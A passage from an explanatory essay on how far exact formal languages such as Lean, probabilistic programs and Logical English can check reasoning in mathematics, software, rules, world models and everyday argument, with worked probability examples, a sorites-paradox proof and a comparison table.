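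The language has to combine physical processes that change continuously with sudden events such as a cable breaking. It also has to distinguish risks with known probabilities from those with unknown probabilities. ARIA has funded theoretical work on the language and pilot projects to find uses for it. By the end of 2025, this work had produced theory and prototypes, but no standard language with a reviewed library comparable to Mathlib.

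Even if the programme succeeds, its proofs will be only as reliable as the world models they use. ARIA's plan allows for this by monitoring the real system and switching to a safe fallback if measurements stop matching the model. The AI system can learn from a failed proof that its proposal is unsafe according to the model. Only measurements can show that the model is wrong, and they may be slow, expensive or dangerous to make. People could judge a short specification such as "no blackout", but they would also have to judge the much longer world model used to prove it. AI models can learn from a vast scientific literature, but very little of it consists of world models with safety specifications.

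### Uncertain, vague and value-laden claims

A long proof in mathematics is as reliable as a short one if every step is valid. When premises are uncertain, adding more of them can make an argument less reliable, because the probability that a valid argument's conclusion is false can be as high as the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Ten premises that are each 95% likely therefore guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 50% likely, and twenty guarantee no minimum probability above zero. If the twenty premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 36%. Most everyday arguments have uncertain premises, so an exact language's ability to support very long chains of reasoning is much less useful in such arguments.

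Probabilistic programming languages let an author state how likely things are and have a program calculate what follows. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it rained last night. The pavement is wet 95% of the time after rain and 10% of the time otherwise. If the pavement is wet, the chance that it rained is

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 80%.

A program can check this calculation, and Lean can prove theorems about probabilities, but someone has to supply the initial numbers. If the chance of rain were only 10%, the result would fall to 51%. People rarely have such numbers for everyday claims, and a made-up figure makes a guess look more precise than it is.

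Vague words cause a different problem. A wait of zero minutes is short, and one extra minute never seems to turn a short wait into a long one. In Lean, these two assumptions lead to an absurd result:

```lean
theorem every_wait_is_short (Short : Nat → Prop) (start : Short 0)
    (step : ∀ n, Short n → Short (n + 1)) (n : Nat) : Short n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => exact start
  | succ n ih => exact step n ih
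```

The proof is valid, so a wait of ten thousand minutes is also short. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox. In an exact language, people usually avoid it by setting a limit, such as 15 minutes. Lawmakers do this deliberately with tax thresholds, because officials need a rule they can apply to everyone in the same way. In conversation, a sharp limit misrepresents what the speaker meant. Scoring how short a wait is from 0 to 1 avoids the sudden jump, but someone then has to decide what score a 15-minute wait gets.

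Controlled languages such as Logical English restrict English grammar so that each sentence has a single logical translation, and people can read the rules without learning a formal notation. This removes ambiguity from the grammar, but a word like "short" is still as vague as in ordinary English. Controlled languages also don't necessarily help models. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, a model got 11 of the 20 traffic rules right when it started from Logical English, one fewer than when it started from ordinary English.

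Miranda is more optimistic about exact languages. He sees no reason in principle why a rich enough one could not express values, relationships and even love, and he points to probability theory as a promising tool. He may be right that exact versions of such ideas exist, but people also have to agree on which version to use. Suppose three siblings inherit £90,000 and want to divide it fairly. "£30,000 each" is an exact rule, and so is "in proportion to need" once they define need. Lean can prove what each rule implies, but it cannot determine which rule is fair.

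Writing down a rule can still help. As de Moura argues, a public specification lets other people see how its authors answered a question of value, even though it doesn't settle the question. If the siblings write down both rules, they at least know what they disagree about.

Models also have few formal examples of everyday reasoning to learn from. Ordinary text is abundant, but people almost never write formal versions of it. Often nobody finds out whether a conclusion was right, and when people reject one, they may disagree about which premise was wrong.

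### Comparing the domains

| Domain | Sound check | Informative feedback | Stock of text | Agreed definitions | Short statement people can judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Yes, from goal states and errors | Large in prose, modest in Lean | Mostly | Often |
| Software | Yes, for the properties stated | Yes, from proofs and tests | Large for code, small for specifications | Where standards exist | Often, but it may leave a lot out |
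| Rules and policies | Only for what follows from the formal rules | Good with worked examples, otherwise weak | Large in prose, small in formal versions | For many tax rules, less so for open terms | For single rules, rarely for a body of law |
| Physical and social world | Only within the world model | From measurements, often slow or costly | Large in prose, very small for world models with specifications | For physical quantities, less so for social terms | Sometimes, but the world model is long |
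| Everyday reasoning | Only for the inference or calculation | Rarely | Very large in prose, almost none in exact form | Rarely | Rarely, because the exact version is open to dispute |
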